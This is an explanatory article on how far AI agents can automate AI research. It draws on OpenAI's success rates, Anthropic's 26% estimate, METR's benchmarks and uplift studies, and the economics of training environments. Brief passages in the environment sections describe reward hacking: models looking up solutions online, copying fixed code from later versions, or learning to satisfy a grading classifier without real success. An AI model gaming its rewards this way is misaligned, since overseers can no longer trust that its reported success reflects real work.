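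Agents clearly do better at present on verifiable work than on open-ended work, but there is much weaker evidence that the gap is growing, and the lack of a metric may not fully explain it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. Performance was measurable, and the agents could spend thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, yet their best attempts achieved only 15% of the paper's gain. Agents also stop early on tasks that have a metric. Kirgis and colleagues point out that on PostTrainBench, which automatically scores agents on how well they train small language models, GPT-5.5 kept stopping before its time ran out, and people had to tell it to continue.

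## What agents can and cannot do in a frontier laboratory's research

OpenAI and Anthropic can observe how their agents perform on their own researchers' tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

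A person still has to choose the intern's task and define it well, as the designer of a training environment does for an agent. An intern in this sense therefore needs roughly the skills that such environments can train.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, which estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The table shows the figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

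| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users).

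### How OpenAI decides that a task succeeded

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether each task succeeded. It grouped tasks by how long a person would probably need to complete them. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and, from its main chart, any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison used an updated method, so the two reports don't form a single series.

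Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the classifier can settle the outcome of 60, of which 28 succeeded. The reported rate is 47%, but the true rate could be anything from 28%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. The unclear tasks are also unlikely to be a random selection. It is easy to check whether a repaired program runs, but a suggestion about what to try next may leave no evidence of whether it was any good, so the reported rate mostly describes research work that can be checked.

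OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could raise the overall success rate even if the agents didn't improve. If agents succeeded at a constant 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, the overall rate would be 30% when monitoring made up 10% of the delegated work and 47% when it made up 40%. Grouping tasks by human time doesn't remove this effect, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task fall in the same group. OpenAI also reports that researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would instead hide some of the improvement.

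The agents also used more computing power. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of it a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Some of the increase came from more tasks and more expensive models, but if agents also used more computing power on each task, that may have raised their success rate.

The agents are more useful than their unaided success rate suggests, because people can step in. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that gets stuck at OpenAI can get a sentence of advice and finish the task, whereas in a training environment it would usually earn a low reward.

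### Six phases of research

OpenAI classified the work that agents do using a list of tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, and economists use it to track automation. Its entries on computer research are too vague to be much help here, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at frontier laboratories, grouped into six phases.

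The three families of environments (competitions, paper replication and research gyms) cover these phases unevenly.

| Phase | What it includes | Competitions | Paper replication | Research gyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Only within a task | Only within a task | Only within a task |
| Design | Research ideas, engineering specifications | Choice of model | Experiments, but rarely the main idea | New methods |
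| Build | Code, datasets | Code | Code | Code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Short runs | Short runs | Short runs |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside work | Only through the score | Judged directly | Only through the score |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | No | Some write-ups | No |

Agents get by far the most practice in the Build phase, but even there they train mainly on code. Competitions and research gyms usually supply the data, so an agent earns no reward for collecting a good dataset. In the Decide phase, an agent may choose which of its programs to improve next, but not whether the competition is worth entering.

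Epoch AI's Run phase includes monitoring runs, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping the service for users stable. An agent with one GPU and a 12-hour limit learns something about monitoring but very little about the other two. Analysis matters in competitions because an agent that misreads its results will probably choose a worse program, but the reward doesn't distinguish a correct explanation from a lucky guess. Replication tasks can reward the explanation itself, as Faraday's judge does.

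OpenAI's success rates don't follow this pattern of coverage. Agents do well at monitoring, which belongs to Run, though the public environments barely cover Run, and they do badly at writing serving code, which fits best under Build, though all three families reward Build. The lack of a metric can't explain the low rate on serving code, because a computer can check the code's output and measure its speed. A likelier explanation is that serving code has to fit into a large existing system, whereas most of the environments involve writing a short program from scratch. The monitoring tasks may also be easier, since many training failures look alike.

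OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced, even in August. This is weak evidence about what the agents can do. A decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take 100,000 words, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all the planning. The share also depends on what people choose to delegate. OpenAI separately states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

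The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than generating ideas. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report still partly agree. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about pre-training. One of them had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas. These are impressions from inside one company, but they suggest that agents have started to contribute to the Design phase.

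### Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work

Anthropic measures how much of its research and development Claude does, rather than how often Claude succeeds. It introduced the measure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

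The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

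In one example from Anthropic, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer to make the final decision on whether to deploy it.

Three features of the method make the 26% hard to interpret. Claude is judging its own work, and Epoch AI's tests on its own work found that models prefer their own output to better work by people. The Rundown AI points out that Anthropic also weights tasks by the human time they take, so a ten-minute decision about how to use a month of computing time gets very little weight. Finally, the index counts only work that reaches level 4. If much of the work was just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have raised a quarter of the work to level 4 within six months.

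Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify these numbers. Until they do, the estimate is good evidence that Claude's role grew quickly, but weaker evidence of how large it is now. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because the amount of work a laboratory delegates doesn't determine how often that work succeeds.

### From RE-Bench to measuring acceleration

METR's early evidence came from *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks it released in 2024. Each task has a measurable result, such as making a GPU program faster. METR compared agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

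| Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours in total, over several attempts | The experts scored about twice as high as the best agent |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, which is a large advantage under a two-hour limit, but people gained more from additional time. PaperBench later showed a similar pattern. Whether agents or people do better can therefore depend on the time limit chosen for the comparison.

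Those models are now two years old, and METR has since had trouble finding tasks long enough to test their successors. One of its standard measures is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) held, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but finding out how long each one takes means paying skilled people to work on it for days or weeks.

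METR has also begun to measure how much faster people work with a newer model. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task very similar to one in *RE-Bench*. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison of the two models, but the study covers only one task, and that task has an ideal metric because anyone can time a script.

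Measuring the acceleration of a whole laboratory is much harder. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. As The Rundown AI notes, the estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

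The 1.9 and Anthropic's 26% fit together only if agents also speed up work they don't lead. If agents take over a share p of the work and do it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Going 1.9 times as fast would also require faster progress on the tasks where Claude only assists or collaborates, or something else, such as more computing power. The same formula explains why OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the bottleneck. If agents did half of the work instantly, research would go only twice as fast.

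Anthropic's safety policy defines progress as "dramatically accelerated" when its pace is twice the fastest sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, and the confidence interval includes values on both sides, so the estimate alone doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. Under the policy, Anthropic also meets the threshold if it expects to reach that pace, which supports Cotra's reading. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

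Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That outcome would require either that progress on clearly defined tasks carries over to the rest of AI research or that the rest matters little, and METR's figure can't establish either.

Staff surveys are a poor substitute for such measurements. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This suggests they value the agents highly, but METR (2026) considered a similar survey at Anthropic weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers of this kind.

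### What laboratories buy and what they build

Laboratories could use reinforcement learning to make their agents better at this work, and they already spend heavily on environments for other kinds of work. In an Epoch AI newsletter from early 2026, Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. They also gathered information from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier laboratories and newer AI companies.

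Most of the people asked about prices put a single task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. At the usual prices, $1 billion spent only on tasks, and not on the environments around them, would buy between 500,000 and five million. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

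Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that laboratories spend about $2,400 on computing power per task. Machine-learning tasks can cost more than that. For example, 64 day-long attempts at one Kaggle competition, each using one GPU, would cost $3,840 at an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour.

Interviewees said resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment. A model may, for example, look up the solution online or find the corrected code in a later version of the same project. Closing these loopholes usually takes several rounds of testing. One laboratory researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to produce website copies with too many bugs to be useful for training.

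Tasks also have to be difficult but not impossible. Several people wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. Yang and colleagues chose their 12 competitions by a similar rule. Research problems that take a week per attempt are hard even to screen this way.

Demand was mainly for environments that cover coding and office work, such as updating customer records. Prime Intellect has also offered payments for environments that include nanoGPT speedruns, which are an AI research task. Laboratories were building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret and partly because they have expertise in fields such as AI research. Some laboratories therefore probably train on research tasks they designed, but Barber and Denain don't establish that any does.

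It is also unknown whether laboratories turn their researchers' everyday tasks into training data, and the public figures are consistent with either possibility. OpenAI has most of the necessary parts: requests from researchers, agents that carry them out, and a classifier that labels many of the outcomes. Using the labels as rewards would be an obvious step, but a risky one, because an agent could learn to produce whatever evidence the classifier accepts as success. If laboratories already do this, the rise from 23% to 46% might partly reflect training on the same kinds of task. Otherwise, a large source of training data may still be unused.

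### The case that AI research can be checked

Much AI research produces numerical results, which is one reason for optimism about automating it. A change to the training program either lowers the loss or doesn't, a new GPU program is faster or slower than the old one, and a finished model gets a score on each benchmark. In this respect, AI research is easier to grade than most sciences, because an agent can run the entire experiment on a computer.

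Speed improvements are probably the best case for agents. If a new program returns the same numbers as the old one in half the time, the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and an engineer can confirm it with a short test on the large cluster.

Laboratories also hold records of past experiments, including failures that never appear in papers. They could turn these records into training tasks that reward a model for accurately predicting known results, without running new experiments. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, so the supply of records is growing.

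The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A laboratory could use the same comparison as a reward. If a match means choosing the same step as the researcher, however, the reward would teach a model to imitate the researchers, including their mistakes. Checking what happened after each step would be a better test, but the session records only contain the results of the steps that people took.

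### Where the checking breaks down

A method that wins in a small experiment can lose in a large one. For many methods, the loss falls with computing power C roughly as

loss = a · C^(−b)

where a sets the starting level and b how quickly the method improves. In this invented example, method A has a = 3.0 and b = 0.05, while method B has a = 3.1 and b = 0.06. C is 1 for the small experiment.

| Computing power | Loss of method A | Loss of method B | Better method |
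|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.100 | A |
| 10 | 2.674 | 2.700 | A |
| 1,000 | 2.124 | 2.048 | B |

An agent rewarded for its results in the small experiment would learn to reject B, even though B is the better choice for a large model. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but in their measurements the transformer was already better in the small experiments.

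This problem is partly solvable. The first two rows show B catching up, and extending the trend puts the crossing point at about 27 times the small budget. An environment could therefore reward correct predictions about larger runs. In a similar *RE-Bench* task, the agent must choose the best settings for a larger training run but may carry out only small ones. But the predictions are sensitive to noise. If B's loss in the second row were 0.01 higher or lower by chance, the predicted crossing would move to 50 or 17 times the small budget. Someone also has to pay for the larger runs that provide the correct answers.

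The largest runs pose a different difficulty, because a laboratory can do very few of them. With a single attempt, GRPO has no others to compare it with, so the advantage is zero. Methods that don't need a group, such as the one from Du and colleagues, still need many scored examples. A large run also combines many changes at once. If a model with 20 new features turns out better than expected, its final score doesn't show which of them helped.

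This objection applies mainly to designing a large run. Keeping it running smoothly involves hundreds of smaller decisions, such as whether to restart after a sudden jump in the loss, and many of them have a visible effect within hours. This quick feedback may be one reason agents already do well at monitoring.

The most fundamental objection concerns how researchers choose what to study. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to cover whatever is easy to measure, such as fine-tuning a small model. A researcher at a laboratory may have to coordinate five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. Epoch AI split decisions that depend on "taste", such as whether to scale up a new post-training recipe, into especially fine categories because people seem to disagree about them. Expert opinion could be used to grade these decisions, but models barely beat chance at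 predicting it on *TASTE*, and experts can also be wrong.

Later results sometimes provide a more objective grade. If a laboratory tries two recipes at full scale, it learns which was better. Usually it tries one and abandons the other, so nobody finds out whether the abandoned recipe would have been better. Records used to train a model would therefore include outcomes for the projects researchers favoured and almost none for those they turned down. A laboratory could correct for this by running a random sample of rejected proposals. That would be practical for experiments that take a few GPU-hours, but hardly for a run that occupies its main cluster for months.
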